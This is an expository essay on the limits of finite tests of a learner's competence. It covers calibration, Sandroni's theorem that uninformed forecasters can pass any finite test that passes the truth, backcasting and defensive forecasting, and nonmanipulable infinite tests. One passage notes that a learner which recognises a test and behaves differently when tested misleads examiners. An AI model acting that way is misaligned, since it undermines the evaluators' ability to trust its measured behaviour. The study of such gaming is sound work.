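# What finite tests can show about the competence of a learning system

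## What is being tested, and what is a pass supposed to show?

A finite test is an examination that ends after a set number of answers and results in a verdict, usually pass or fail. Schools and employers give such tests to people, and engineers give them to computer programs that learn from data, including AI models. Examiners nearly always want to know about answers they have not seen, such as how the candidate will do next month or on questions that were not on the test. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have all studied how far the verdict supports conclusions about those unseen answers, and much of the theory uses rain forecasting as its example.

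Suppose an airport tries out a weather forecaster for 100 days. Each evening she states the probability of rain for the next day, and the manager later records whether it rained. At the end, he uses a rule he fixed beforehand to decide whether to hire her. If she passes, he would like to conclude that she understands the local weather and will still be worth her salary in the winter, but his evidence consists only of 100 forecasts and their outcomes.

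It can be hard to say whether a probabilistic forecast was wrong. Foster and Vohra (2011), in their survey *Calibration*, ask whether a forecast of a 25 percent chance of rain was in error if it then rained. A single day can contradict only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent, and for this reason Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, holds that only a proper statistical test can falsify a probabilistic forecast. A long record can still be strong evidence against a forecaster. Foster and Vohra quote Philip Tetlock's finding that between 1985 and 2005 optimistic pundits gave probabilities of 65 percent to rosy scenarios that came about only 15 percent of the time.

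### The parties and the test

The forecaster is a *learner*, meaning any system, such as a person or a program, that turns data into predictions or behaviour. For programs, we distinguish the *learning algorithm*, which is the procedure that takes in training data and returns a predictor, from a *fitted model*, which is the predictor produced by one run of that procedure. If a supplier runs his algorithm on ten years of records from the airport, the software he delivers is a fitted model. The same algorithm would have returned a different model if he had used a different ten years, or in many cases only a different random seed.

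*Nature* is the unknown probability process that generates the outcomes. It determines the chance of rain tomorrow, given everything that has happened so far. An informed forecaster announces exactly these chances. An ignorant forecaster knows how the manager will mark the sheet but nothing about nature. In *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) describe the tester's problem as finding out whether the supposed expert knows anything relevant about the process that the tester does not. Having such knowledge is a fair working definition of competence in forecasting.

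A *test* is a function that takes the n forecasts and the n outcomes and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. It is finite if everyone knows n in advance. In Pomatto's version, the forecaster hands over her whole theory at the start, giving a probability for every possible sequence of weather, whereas the airport's forecaster works one day at a time. The tester chooses the test first, the forecaster then announces her theory, and the data come last, so she can study the test before she commits herself. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, takes a pass to mean only that the test does not reject the forecasts, which is a much weaker claim than that the forecaster is competent.

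### Two ways for the verdict to be wrong

The manager is testing the hypothesis that a forecaster knows the true chances. He can turn away a forecaster who does know them, which is a type I error (rejecting a true hypothesis), or hire one who does not, which is a type II error (accepting a false one).

Suppose the forecaster announces a 30 percent chance of rain every day for 100 days, and the manager passes her if it rains on 21 to 39 of them. If 30 percent is the true chance on each day and the days are independent, she passes about 96 times in 100. The other 4 times, she fails through bad luck despite being competent. Now suppose a clerk copies the seasonal average of 30 percent from an almanac and announces it every evening. In truth, half of the days have a 55 percent chance of rain and the other half 5 percent, and an informed forecaster could tell which days are which. The clerk cannot,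 yet he passes nearly 99 times in 100. His pass rate is slightly higher than the forecaster's in the first case because the total number of rainy days varies less when the days differ in this way.

A manager can avoid rejecting experts by passing everybody, or avoid hiring frauds by failing everybody, but it is hard to avoid both errors. The difficulty is easiest to see in a one-day trial. If the manager insists on rejecting an informed forecaster no more than 5 percent of the time, he may fail her on a rainy day only if she gave rain a chance of 5 percent or less. Anyone who says "50 percent" therefore passes whether or not it rains. Foster and Vohra also use the one-day case to argue that a test that must not reject correct forecasts practically has to pass everyone after one period.

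Pomatto states two demands on a test, one for each of the two errors, using a small number ε, say 0.05. First, an informed forecaster must pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever process in the class under consideration generates the data (economists call this passing the truth). Second, for every strategy open to an uninformed forecaster, including random guessing, there must be at least one process in the class under which he passes with probability at most ε. A test that violates the second demand badly enough is manipulable, meaning that some strategy is likely to pass however the data turn out. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) remark in *A nonmanipulable test* that such a test has essentially no power to reject a strategic expert.

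The test must protect the expert under every process, but it need only put the fraud at risk of failing under one, which may not be the process that governs the weather at this airport. Pomatto justifies the weaker demand by looking at the fraud's incentives. Suppose a forecaster who declines the test gets 0, one who passes gets a reward, and one who fails suffers a loss. A fraud who judges each strategy by its worst expected result will decline if his worst-case chance of passing is low enough, while the expert, who is nearly sure to pass, will take the test. If the reward is ten times the loss, that worst-case chance has to be below 1 in 11. The argument depends on the fraud being a pessimist. A fraud who thinks the weather will probably favor his forecasts may take the test anyway, and then the manager has only the test result to go on.

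The hypothesis being tested here comes from someone who wants the job, whereas ordinary statistics mostly tests hypotheses whose proposers have no stake in the result. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) therefore calls the subject "strategic hypothesis testing".

### Four claims that a pass might support

If the candidate is instead a piece of software and it passes, the manager may conclude any of four things, which people easily confuse.

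From a pass, a tester may conclude that the system's answers on the test were right. This requires a correct answer key (or, if the answers are probabilities, a sensible scoring rule) and honest marking. It doesn't show how the system produced the answers, since a stored table of answers would have earned the same marks.

He may believe that this fitted model will do well on similar cases. Here the useful quantity is *risk*, the expected loss on a new case. Write f for the model, X for what it sees, Y for the true outcome and ℓ for a loss function that measures how bad a wrong prediction is. The risk of f is then

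R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where E is the average over new cases (X, Y) from some distribution P. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate. The number has no meaning until somebody states P, and the same model can have a low risk on one distribution and a high one on another. To get from the test score to the risk, the manager needs an argument about sampling: that the test cases came from P, independently, and that the supplier did not use them to build the model.

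He may believe that the learning algorithm is good, and order the same product for an airport in another country. That airport will receive a different model, fitted to different data, so the relevant quantity is the risk averaged over all the training sets that the algorithm might have received. A single model can be better or worse than this average because of the data it happened to be trained on. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, complain that researchers treat the question of how good a model is as interchangeable with the question of how good the algorithm is. Researchers will claim that logistic regression, a standard statistical method, performs well on a problem, when they have tested only one model on data they had set aside. A claim about the algorithm needs evidence or theory about repeated training, and Luo and Barber show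 that this can be impossible to obtain even where the model itself is easy to assess.

Finally, he may believe that the system will behave well in conditions the test did not sample. If the 100 days ran from June to September, they contained no snow, and a longer summer trial would not have contained any either. He needs something besides the score to support this belief, such as knowledge of how the system produces its forecasts, or physical reasons to think that whatever makes it good at summer rain also makes it good at snow.

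### Why the record alone does not settle the wider claims

David Hume argued in 1739 that every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the unobserved resemble the observed. As Henderson reconstructs the argument in *The Problem of Induction*, pure reasoning cannot prove this assumption, because the course of nature could change without contradiction, and an appeal to past experience would assume the very thing in dispute. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman added another difficulty. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so one might predict that the next emerald after t will be green or that it will be blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that the observations confirm both predictions to the same degree unless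 something rules out "grue" as a fit term for predictions. Likewise, the forecaster's record fits "she is reliable" and "she is reliable until day 100" equally well, so scoring it cannot show which is true.

Philosophers have not agreed on a reply to Hume. Henderson reports a response from John Norton, Samir Okasha and others, who hold that each inductive inference rests on a particular factual assumption about how the future will resemble the past, rather than on a single principle of uniformity behind them all. Whether or not this solves Hume's problem, it helps testers, because they can write down their assumption and ask what supports it.

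A tester who assumes that his sample is random can often make that assumption true by how he draws it. Take Henderson's example of an urn in which 60 percent of the balls are white. If you draw 100 balls, putting each one back before the next draw, between 50 and 70 of them will be white about 97 times in 100. This follows by calculation alone, and the same calculation for other urns shows why a large random sample usually resembles the population it came from. Random sampling even makes the grue problem somewhat less serious. If a tenth of the emeralds in a vault were blue, a random draw of 100 would be all green with probability 0.9 to the power 100, or about 3 in 100,000. An all-green sample is therefore strong evidence that the vault does not contain many blue stones.

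But every case the conclusion covers must have a chance of being drawn. An examiner who picks 100 questions at random from a bank of 50,000 can draw conclusions about the whole bank, but the airport manager cannot pick days at random from next winter. Henderson describes a persistent worry of this kind about the probabilistic answer to Hume, which is that observations in general may not be like draws from an "Urn of Nature".

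The calculation shows that the method is usually right over many samples. Henderson, following Ian Hacking, warns that this does not make the conclusion highly credible for the particular sample drawn. A probability for that particular case requires prior probabilities for the possible contents of the urn. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every proportion of white balls as equally likely beforehand, so after 100 white balls in 100 draws, the next ball has a probability of 101/102, about 0.99, of being white. Different prior probabilities would give a different figure.

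### Three obstacles

The inference from a pass to a wider claim can fail for three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy.

A test with too few trials can mislead by chance. More trials reduce this risk, but slowly. The share of white balls in 1,000 draws from an urn falls within 3 percentage points of the true share about as often as the share in 100 draws falls within 10.

A test-taker may also adapt to the test, and then extra trials may make no difference or even help an incompetent one pass. In an example from Pomatto, the manager has a benchmark forecast that gives some probability to every possible rain record of n days, and he passes anyone whose forecast gave the actual record a higher probability than the benchmark did. The fraud picks one of the 2ⁿ possible records at random, removes it from the benchmark, shares its probability among the rest, and announces the result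 as his forecast. He fails only if the record he removed occurs. His chance of failing is 1 in 1,024 in a ten-day trial and practically nil in a 100-day trial.

The remaining obstacle is that the test cases may differ from the cases of use. This can happen even with an honest learner and plenty of data. Ten thousand summer days of candid forecasts are no evidence of how well the forecaster predicts snow. The examiner can address this by sampling other conditions or finding an independent reason to think the difference does not matter. Adaptation can also create a difference. If a learner can recognise a test and behaves differently when it does, its behaviour in the test is a poor sample of its behaviour in use, however carefully the examiner matched the questions.

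## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass a finite test?

A forecaster who knows nothing can pass a finite test if the test hardly ever fails an informed forecaster, whatever process generates the weather. Sandroni proved this for all such tests in 2003. The first result of this kind covered only one test, calibration. Sandroni's proof reuses the main idea of that result, so calibration is the easiest place to start.

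### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities she states match the frequencies that follow. It rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she said 30 percent, and likewise for every other probability she uses. The airport manager can check this from the record alone. He groups the days by forecast and compares the share of rainy days in each group with the forecast. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) reproduces a check of this kind that the news site FiveThirtyEight published of its own forecasts. Of the 107,962 events to which the site had given a 10 percent chance by June 2019, 9 percent happened.

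Calibration is useful because it lets people act on a forecast without first studying what the forecaster means by the numbers. Foster and Hart imagine a traveller who hears the rain forecast in an unfamiliar city. If the forecast is calibrated, she can apply her own rule, such as getting out the umbrella above 70 percent. They also tell of a large online retailer whose buyers had learned to order more than an old, uncalibrated sales model suggested. When the company replaced that model with a calibrated and much more accurate one, it lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra.

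To put a number on calibration, let m(p) be the number of days with forecast p, out of n days in all, and let ρ(p) be the share of those m(p) days on which it rained. The calibration score is

C = Σ (m(p)/n) · (ρ(p) − p)²,

where the sum runs over all the forecasts used. A score of 0 means perfect calibration. Some authors average the plain distance between ρ(p) and p instead of its square. That version, the calibration error, is easier to read, since an error of 0.1 means that the forecasts were off by 10 percentage points on average.

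Now suppose that the weather alternates, dry one day and wet the next, and that three forecasters are at work.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | dry | wet | dry | wet | |
| Anna | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Ben | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Carla | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.01 |

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated after any even number of days, although Anna has told the airport nothing about which days will be wet and Ben has been right every time. Carla, whose forecasts are nearly as useful as Ben's, has the worst score. Foster and Vohra use this example to suggest that calibration is a weak criterion and easy to meet. (A scoring rule that charges for the distance between each forecast and each outcome does separate Anna from Ben, as Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, point out.)

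### Why the forecaster has to randomise

Anna was lucky with the weather, since her 50 percent forecasts would have been badly calibrated in a month of steady rain. To avoid relying on luck, an ignorant forecaster needs a method that keeps him calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes.

If the forecaster's method is deterministic, meaning that the record up to today fixes tonight's forecast, he cannot guarantee good calibration on every sequence. He fails on the sequence in which it rains whenever he forecasts less than 50 percent and stays dry whenever he forecasts 50 percent or more. Anyone who knows the method can write this sequence down in advance. His forecasts for every group of days are then off by at least 50 percentage points, so his calibration score never falls below 0.25. Real weather is unlikely to follow such a sequence, but a guarantee for all sequences has to cover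 it.

Suppose instead that the forecaster draws his forecast at random each evening, with probabilities that depend on the record. An opponent who controlled the weather and knew the method would know those probabilities but not the draw, so he could no longer make it rain exactly when the forecast is low. The opponent could make it rain every day, but the forecaster would soon see that in the record and raise his forecasts.

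The opponent must choose the weather before he hears the forecast. Foster and Hart note that if he hears it first, he can ruin the forecaster's calibration as before. They also show that a forecaster can achieve a smoothed kind of calibration, which treats a forecast of 69.9 percent almost like one of 70 percent, without randomising and even if the opponent hears each forecast first. The impossibility for deterministic forecasters therefore depends partly on how sharply the manager distinguishes between nearby forecasts.

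### The minimax proof

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomises can make his stated probabilities and the observed frequencies agree as closely as he likes, whatever the data. Hart recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that their report came out in 1991 and that several journals rejected it on the ground that the result "cannot be true".

Hart found a short proof in 1995. He imagines a rainmaker who chooses each day's weather to make the forecaster's final calibration error as large as possible. The forecaster tries to minimize that error, so the two are playing a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

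The proof first makes the game finite by fixing the number of days, n, and allowing the forecaster only k evenly spaced forecasts. With k = 10, these are 5, 15, 25 percent and so on up to 95 percent. Each player then has a finite, though enormous, number of strategies.

Next, let the rainmaker move first. He chooses a strategy, which may involve random draws, and tells the forecaster what it is, but not how the draws will come out. The forecaster is now in effect an informed forecaster. Each evening he works out the chance of rain tomorrow from the rainmaker's strategy and the record so far, and announces the nearest allowed forecast.

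His calibration error comes from rounding and chance. Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2k), which is 5 percentage points when k = 10. Chance also makes the number of wet days in a group of m days differ from the expected number, typically by no more than ½√m. The sum of these limits over the k groups is largest when the days are spread evenly, and dividing it by n gives an expected error of at most ½√(k/n). This is no more than 1/(2k) if n is at least k³. The two errors then add up to at most 1/k, so with k = 10, 1,000 days are enough for an expected error of 10 percentage points or less.

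The last step reverses the order of play. So far the forecaster has a good reply to each of the rainmaker's strategies, provided he knows it in advance. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that he also has a single randomised strategy that guarantees an equally good result against every rainmaker, without this knowledge. Hart remarks that this kind of step is normally a fallacy, since every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of all children. It is valid here because both players have finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. Matching pennies shows why randomising matters. One player wins if the two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so a player who must show his coin first always loses. If he tosses it instead, he breaks even on average whatever his opponent does.

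The ignorant forecaster therefore gets the same guarantee that the proof gives to someone who knew the rainmaker's entire plan. Guaranteeing an expected error of 5 points takes 8,000 days, or about 22 years, and guaranteeing 1 point takes a million days. Better methods might take fewer days, but Hart cites a result of Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than about n to the power −0.472, where n is the number of days. Hart's own proof gives n to the power −1/3.

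### How simple such a forecaster can be

The minimax argument proves that a suitable strategy exists without constructing one. A direct search would be hopeless, because even with only ten days and 11 allowed forecasts, there are 11 to the power 1,023 deterministic methods to mix. But for calibration, researchers have found methods simple enough to carry out by hand.

In Foster and Hart's procedure, the forecaster tracks a surplus for each allowed forecast, which is the number of wet days that followed it minus the number it implied. Suppose he has forecast a 40 percent chance of rain on 20 evenings, and rain followed 11 times. The forecast implied 8 wet days, so the surplus is +3. He has also forecast 50 percent on 20 evenings, and rain followed 9 times, so the surplus is −1. Tonight he chooses between these two neighbouring forecasts at random, with probabilities inversely proportional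 to the size of their surpluses, so he says 40 percent with probability 1/4 and 50 percent with probability 3/4.

We can see why this works by using the sum of the squared surpluses to measure how bad his record is. If he announces p, and the surplus at p is G, then rain adds 2G(1 − p) to the sum and a dry day adds −2Gp, apart from a further term that never exceeds 1. If he had simply announced 40 percent, rain would have added 3.6. With the random choice, the expected addition is 0.15 whether it rains or not, because it has rained too often on days with one forecast and too rarely on days with the neighbouring forecast, and the two effects nearly cancel. The further terms add up to at most n after n days. This is negligible because the sum for a badly calibrated record grows in proportion to n².

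He can always find such a pair unless some forecast has a surplus of exactly zero, in which case he announces that one. Any error in a forecast of 0 percent must come from too much rain, and any error in a forecast of 100 percent from too little, so the surplus must change sign somewhere in between. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because the forecaster repairs his past record and does not try to predict the weather.

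*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys a family of methods that work this way, an approach Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced in 2005. A defensive forecaster starts from the formula the tester will use to score him. He chooses each forecast so that, whatever the outcome, the next error is not in the same direction as his earlier errors.

In the simplest example, the manager compares only the average forecast with the overall share of wet days. The forecaster says 0 percent on the first evening. Each evening after that, he says 100 percent if it rained that day and 0 percent if it did not. His forecasts therefore add up to the number of wet days before the last day of the trial, which differs from the full count by at most one. After 100 days, the averages agree to within 1 percentage point, whatever the weather. An informed forecaster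 would often do worse. If the true chance of rain is 50 percent every day and she says so, the number of wet days falls within one of her predicted 50 only about 24 percent of the time.

A manager who also failed anyone whose 0 or 100 percent forecast proved wrong would catch this man as soon as the weather changed. But a calibrated defensive forecaster is not much more complicated. His error on a past day is 1 if it was wet or 0 if it was dry, minus what he forecast. For each candidate forecast p, he adds up these errors, giving the most weight to days on which he forecast something close to p. If the total is positive or zero at 100 percent, he announces 100. Otherwise, if it is negative or zero at 0 percent, he announces 0. In the remaining cases he announces a p at which the total is zero, which a computer can find by repeatedly halving the interval in which the sign changes.

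Finally, the forecaster randomly rounds each computed value to an allowed forecast, which gives calibration in the ordinary sense. If allowed forecasts are 5 points apart, he rounds 89 percent to 90 with probability 0.8 and to 85 with probability 0.2 (Perdomo and Recht swap these two probabilities). He can also meet several criteria at once by combining their requirements in one weighted sum. For instance, he can stay calibrated while matching the accuracy of the best linear formula for the same data, and he still needs no knowledge of meteorology.

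### Looking for patterns

The manager might try to catch such people by looking for patterns. Foster and Vohra consider weather that repeats the cycle dry, dry, wet, wet, and a forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance of rain every day. He is calibrated over the whole record, and also on the odd-numbered days alone and the even-numbered days alone. But a wet day always follows two dry ones, and he still gives it only a 50 percent chance.

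A *checking rule* selects days based only on what came before them, such as every even-numbered day or every day after two dry ones. The manager then compares forecasts with outcomes on only the selected days. He can also narrow the rule by forecast, for instance to days after two dry ones when the forecast was below 50 percent.

Adding more rules of this kind does not expose the ignorant forecaster either. Ehud Lehrer proved in 2001 that the forecaster can satisfy any countable collection of rules based on past weather, and in 2003 Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra extended the result to rules that also take the forecasts into account. A collection is countable if one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on, even without end. One can number all possible computer programs this way, and so all the checking rules that they could carry out. In the long run, then, he would pass every comparison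 of forecasts with frequencies that a computer could make, though at any given date he may still be failing some of them.

Foster and Vohra explain that if a forecaster satisfied all conceivable rules, including those that no program could carry out, the predictions would eventually agree with the future as well as the past, which only someone with real knowledge could ensure. But the manager cannot use this standard on a finite record, because one of the conceivable rules always happens to select exactly the days that turned out wet. An expert who rightly said 50 percent every day looks badly wrong on those days, so a manager who applied every rule would reject the experts he wants to hire.

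### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni asked what happens if the manager replaces calibration with another finite test. The only condition is that the test passes the truth, meaning that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. A calibration test with a large enough error limit meets this condition.

In Foster and Vohra's version of the theorem, if a finite test passes the truth with probability 1 − ε, then some forecasting method that uses no knowledge of nature passes the test with probability at least 1 − ε on every one of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of outcomes. The latter probability comes entirely from the forecaster's random draws. Olszewski and Sandroni call such tests manipulable.

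The proof follows the one for calibration. The rainmaker picks a sequence of n outcomes, at random if he likes, and the forecaster wins if he passes the test. Suppose the forecaster knows the probability with which the rainmaker picks each sequence. These probabilities define a process P that nature might have used. If the forecaster announces the conditional probabilities under P, he passes with probability at least 1 − ε, because the test guarantees this for anyone who announces the true probabilities. By the minimax theorem, there is then a single randomised method that does as well against every rainmaker, including one who picks a fixed sequence.

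There are infinitely many possible forecasts between 0 and 100 percent, so Sandroni uses a more general minimax theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953. For rain and no rain over n days, von Neumann's version is also enough. Each deterministic method passes on some of the 2ⁿ sequences and fails on the others. Methods that pass on the same sequences are equivalent in the game, so there are only finitely many different methods to consider.

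According to Foster and Vohra, the deeper reason is that the rainmaker gains nothing by randomising. If he chooses at random among several processes, the result is another process, and the test has to pass an expert who knows that process too. Because the manager has promised never to fail an expert, the ignorant forecaster therefore has a good reply to everything the rainmaker could do.

A small example helps explain the theorem. After n days, the manager takes the probability that the forecaster gave to each day's outcome, which is her chance of rain if the day was wet and her chance of no rain if it was dry. He multiplies these together to get the probability that she gave to the whole record, and fails her if it is below ε × 2⁻ⁿ.

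A forecaster who announces the true chances fails this test with probability less than ε. The product is then the true probability of the record, so she fails only when a record occurs whose true probability is below ε × 2⁻ⁿ. There are at most 2ⁿ such records, so their total probability is less than 2ⁿ × ε × 2⁻ⁿ = ε.

A forecaster who says "50 percent" every day gives every record a probability of exactly 2⁻ⁿ. This is above the limit, so he passes whatever the weather, without needing to randomise. The test can fail a forecaster whose forecasts depart from 50 percent and turn out badly. With n = 100 and ε = 0.05, for example, a clerk who copies 30 percent from an almanac every evening fails if it rains on 44 days or more.

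### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem proves that a successful method exists, but it doesn't give an efficient way to find one. The defensive methods do, for calibration and similar criteria in which the score is an average of errors. For an arbitrary test, the forecaster may have to solve a game in which the rainmaker can choose among 2ⁿ sequences for a trial of n days, or about 10³⁰ for 100 days. Whether the forecaster can solve it depends on his computing power.

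The forecaster also has to know the test. Even so, the manager can't defeat him by drawing the test at random after the forecasts are in, if every test that might be drawn passes the truth with probability 1 − ε. The whole procedure of drawing a test and applying it then passes the truth with that probability too, so the theorem covers it. Foster and Vohra add that a few of the tests may even wrongly fail the expert, as long as the manager seldom draws them.

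This argument assumes that the forecaster knows which tests are in the hat and how likely each one is. If he is wrong about that, he has no guarantee. For example, the manager might seal one particular weather record in an envelope, and fail the forecaster if exactly that record occurs and he gave it a probability below 5 percent. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes this test with probability at least 0.95. One who doesn't know which record is in the envelope cannot protect himself against failing, because he cannot give 5 percent to each of 10³⁰ records. However, he fails only if the manager has guessed 100 days of weather correctly, which is very unlikely unless the manager can already predict the weather well. Secrecy helps a tester who already knows something about the weather, or whose test the forecaster has misjudged.

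The result depends most on the condition that the test must accept every conceivable nature. The manager has to be as fair to an expert in a world where it rains only on prime-numbered days as to an expert in ordinary weather. *Merging and testing opinions (2014)* likewise states that someone free to announce any opinion can defeat any test that rarely rejects a correct one. Most managers would be willing to rule out some possibilities beforehand. If they do, the proof may fail, because a rainmaker who draws lots among the permitted processes may produce one that is not permitted, and the test need not pass an expert who announces it.

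Passing also doesn't make a forecast sharp or useful. Perdomo and Recht give an extreme case, adapted here to temperature. Suppose the manager asks each evening for a temperature that the next day's has a 90 percent chance of staying below, and later checks only whether it did so on 90 percent of days. The forecaster can pass without looking at a thermometer by naming an absurdly high temperature on nine evenings out of ten and an absurdly low one on the tenth. Perdomo and Recht conclude that a defensive forecast is only as good as the standard the tester uses to mark it, and that no method can guarantee in advance that the standard suits the data.

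Good calibration is therefore poor evidence of knowledge. Foster and Hart suggest that its frequency among well-known forecasters is unsurprising because it is so easy to achieve, though they do not claim that these forecasters consciously balance new errors against old ones. Bad calibration still counts against a forecaster. The theorem guarantees that some ignorant forecaster can pass, but many others will fail because they lack a method for passing or do not use one. Tetlock's optimistic pundits, for example, failed to stay calibrated when they could have done so by keeping records and doing some arithmetic.

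## Which changes to the test or its assumptions expose an ignorant forecaster?

Sandroni's theorem assumes that the trial has a fixed end date and that the test must pass an informed forecaster, whatever process generates the outcomes. Economists have dropped or weakened these assumptions and found tests that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. They call such tests nonmanipulable, though an ignorant forecaster may still pass one.

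A test of this kind only has to make each ignorant strategy likely to fail on at least one weather record, or under at least one permitted process, and that record may never occur at any airport. Olszewski and Sandroni, who built one well-known example, do not claim that it is likely to reject an uninformed expert or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. They also do not recommend using it.

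### Trials without an end date

Dekel and Feinberg (2004), in *A True Expert Knows which Question Should be Asked*, suggest a test for a trial that can go on forever. The tester asks the forecaster to name a set of endless weather records and fails her if the actual record is not in it. The set must be large enough for an expert to be sure it contains the actual record, but so small that nobody could find such a set by guessing.

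Their notion of smallness comes from topology. A set of records is *nowhere dense* if, whatever the weather has been so far, some further finite stretch of weather would rule out every record in the set. A set is topologically small, or "of the first category", if it is the union of a sequence of nowhere dense sets. Take the set of records in which the share of wet days settles down to 30 percent. The records whose share stays between 29 and 31 percent from day 1,000 onwards form a nowhere dense set, because a long enough drought would always push the share below 29 percent. The same holds for every later starting day, and each record in the original set stays within that range from some day onwards, so the original set is small. But if it rains with probability 30 percent each day, independently, this small set has probability 1 by the law of large numbers.

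Dekel and Feinberg show that every process gives probability 1 to some small set, so an expert can always name such a set. They also show that any particular small set has probability zero under all but a topologically small collection of processes. An ignorant forecaster who names one set is therefore certain to fail under most processes, in this topological sense.

An ignorant forecaster might still do better by choosing his theory at random. In *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated* (2005), Dekel and Feinberg report Sandroni's reply that random choice does beat some tests of this type, and they build one that it cannot beat. They use a Lusin set, an uncountable set of records that has at most countably many members in common with any small set. If the weather follows a record in the Lusin set, the forecaster passes only if her theory gave that exact endless record a positive probability.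 This rule does not hurt the expert, because the records on which she would fail have zero total probability under her theory. If a fraud draws his theory at random, the theories he might draw average out to a single process, which can give positive probability to only countably many records. He is certain to fail on any other record in the Lusin set.

The proof that Lusin sets exist uses the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Suppose a forecaster says 50 percent every day, and the weather is dry every third day and wet otherwise. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that, because the proof relies on this hypothesis, no researcher could work out whether Dekel and Feinberg's test rejects him.

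Their own 2009 test has explicit formulas. The tester starts with a list of records that includes a match for any finite stretch of weather, such as all the records in which it eventually stops raining for good. Around each listed record he draws a neighbourhood of all the records that agree with it up to a certain day. He chooses a day late enough that the forecaster's theory gives the neighbourhood of the i-th record a probability of at most 1/2^(k+i), where k is fixed. These probabilities add up to at most 1/2^k. In the version that can fail a forecaster in finite time, he fails her once the weather has entered one of the neighbourhoods. With k = 5, an expert fails with probability at most 1/32, or about 3 percent.

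Choosing a theory at random does not help the fraud, because the tester uses the same list of records for every theory. Around each listed record, some smaller neighbourhood lies inside the neighbourhoods of nearly all the theories that the fraud might draw. If the observed weather record falls in one of these smaller neighbourhoods, the test exposes him.

The weather that exposes an ignorant forecaster can be very odd. Suppose the tester lists the records in order of their last wet day, and a clerk forecasts a 50 percent chance of rain every day. The clerk fails if the first six days are dry and it rains later. But if it rains on day 10 and then stays dry, the drought has to last at least through day 518 before new rain can expose him this way. If wet and dry days alternate forever, he passes, even though he has missed the pattern completely.

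Olszewski and Sandroni prove that a given fraud is certain to fail their full test, which runs for ever, on all records outside a topologically small set. Such a set can still be large in other senses. For example, all the records in which the share of wet days settles down to any value together form a topologically small set. In a topologically typical record, the share swings for ever between nearly 0 and nearly 100 percent.

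If "large" means probable, the result is almost reversed. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) considers a fraud who has a finite list of processes that he thinks might govern the weather. If the test passes forecasters who use the true process, he has a random strategy that will very probably pass under every process on his list, even in an endless trial. He can approximate the test by one with an end date, so closely that their results rarely differ under the listed processes. Sandroni's theorem then gives him a strategy for the approximate test. A fraud with fifty plausible climate models can therefore very probably pass without knowing which of them is right.

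The same work shows that rejection may take arbitrarily long. For any number of days m, and any test that passes the truth, an ignorant forecaster can find a strategy that is likely to survive the first m days on every record. This is because a tester who stopped on day m and passed everybody he had not yet failed would be running a finite test that passes the truth, so Sandroni's theorem would apply. A forecaster who plans to retire in 30 years can therefore choose a strategy that is likely to survive that long, but he has to fix the horizon in advance. Strategies for longer and longer horizons can approach a limiting strategy, but against a nonmanipulable test the limiting strategy lacks this guarantee, so he has to choose his random draws very precisely.

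Whether a pass is ever final also matters. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that a test that passes the truth is manipulable if every pass becomes final after some finite number of days, even without a common deadline. The manager can escape the theorem only if he is willing to keep the forecaster on trial indefinitely, without ever telling her that she has passed for good.

### Forecasts for weather that never came

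The tests of Dekel and Feinberg and of Olszewski and Sandroni have no end date, but that alone is not enough to expose an ignorant forecaster. They also require her whole theory, including what she would have forecast after weather that did not happen.

Suppose Dina and Emil each announce a 1 percent chance of rain on nine evenings in a row. The first eight days are dry, and it rains on the ninth. According to Dina's theory, if the ninth day had been dry too, it would never have rained again. According to Emil's, the chance would have stayed at 1 percent for ever. Dina therefore gave a probability of only 0.9 percent to eight dry days followed by rain at some time, while Emil gave it 92 percent. If the endless drought is first on the tester's list and k = 5, the limit for its neighbourhood is 1/64, or 1.6 percent, so Dina fails on day 9 and Emil does not. Their nine forecasts were identical,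 so a tester who heard only those forecasts could not tell them apart.

In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni show that this information is essential. They call a test future-independent if rejection on a given day depends only on the weather and the forecasts up to then. An ignorant forecaster can pass any such test almost as reliably as one who knows the true probabilities, even if the tester has unlimited data. The proof again uses a game against a rainmaker. Because each rejection depends on finitely many forecasts, Olszewski and Sandroni can limit the forecaster to a finite set of well-chosen probabilities each evening and then apply a minimax theorem.

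Asking for longer forecasts doesn't change this result. If the forecaster has to give odds each evening for the next ten days, the tester still sees forecasts for only a limited time beyond the actual record. In 2008, Eran Shmaya extended the result to tests that judge daily forecasts only after an endless record. According to Sandroni and Shmaya, the only exceptions are tests too irregular for ordinary probability theory to handle, and their existence depends on the axiom of choice.

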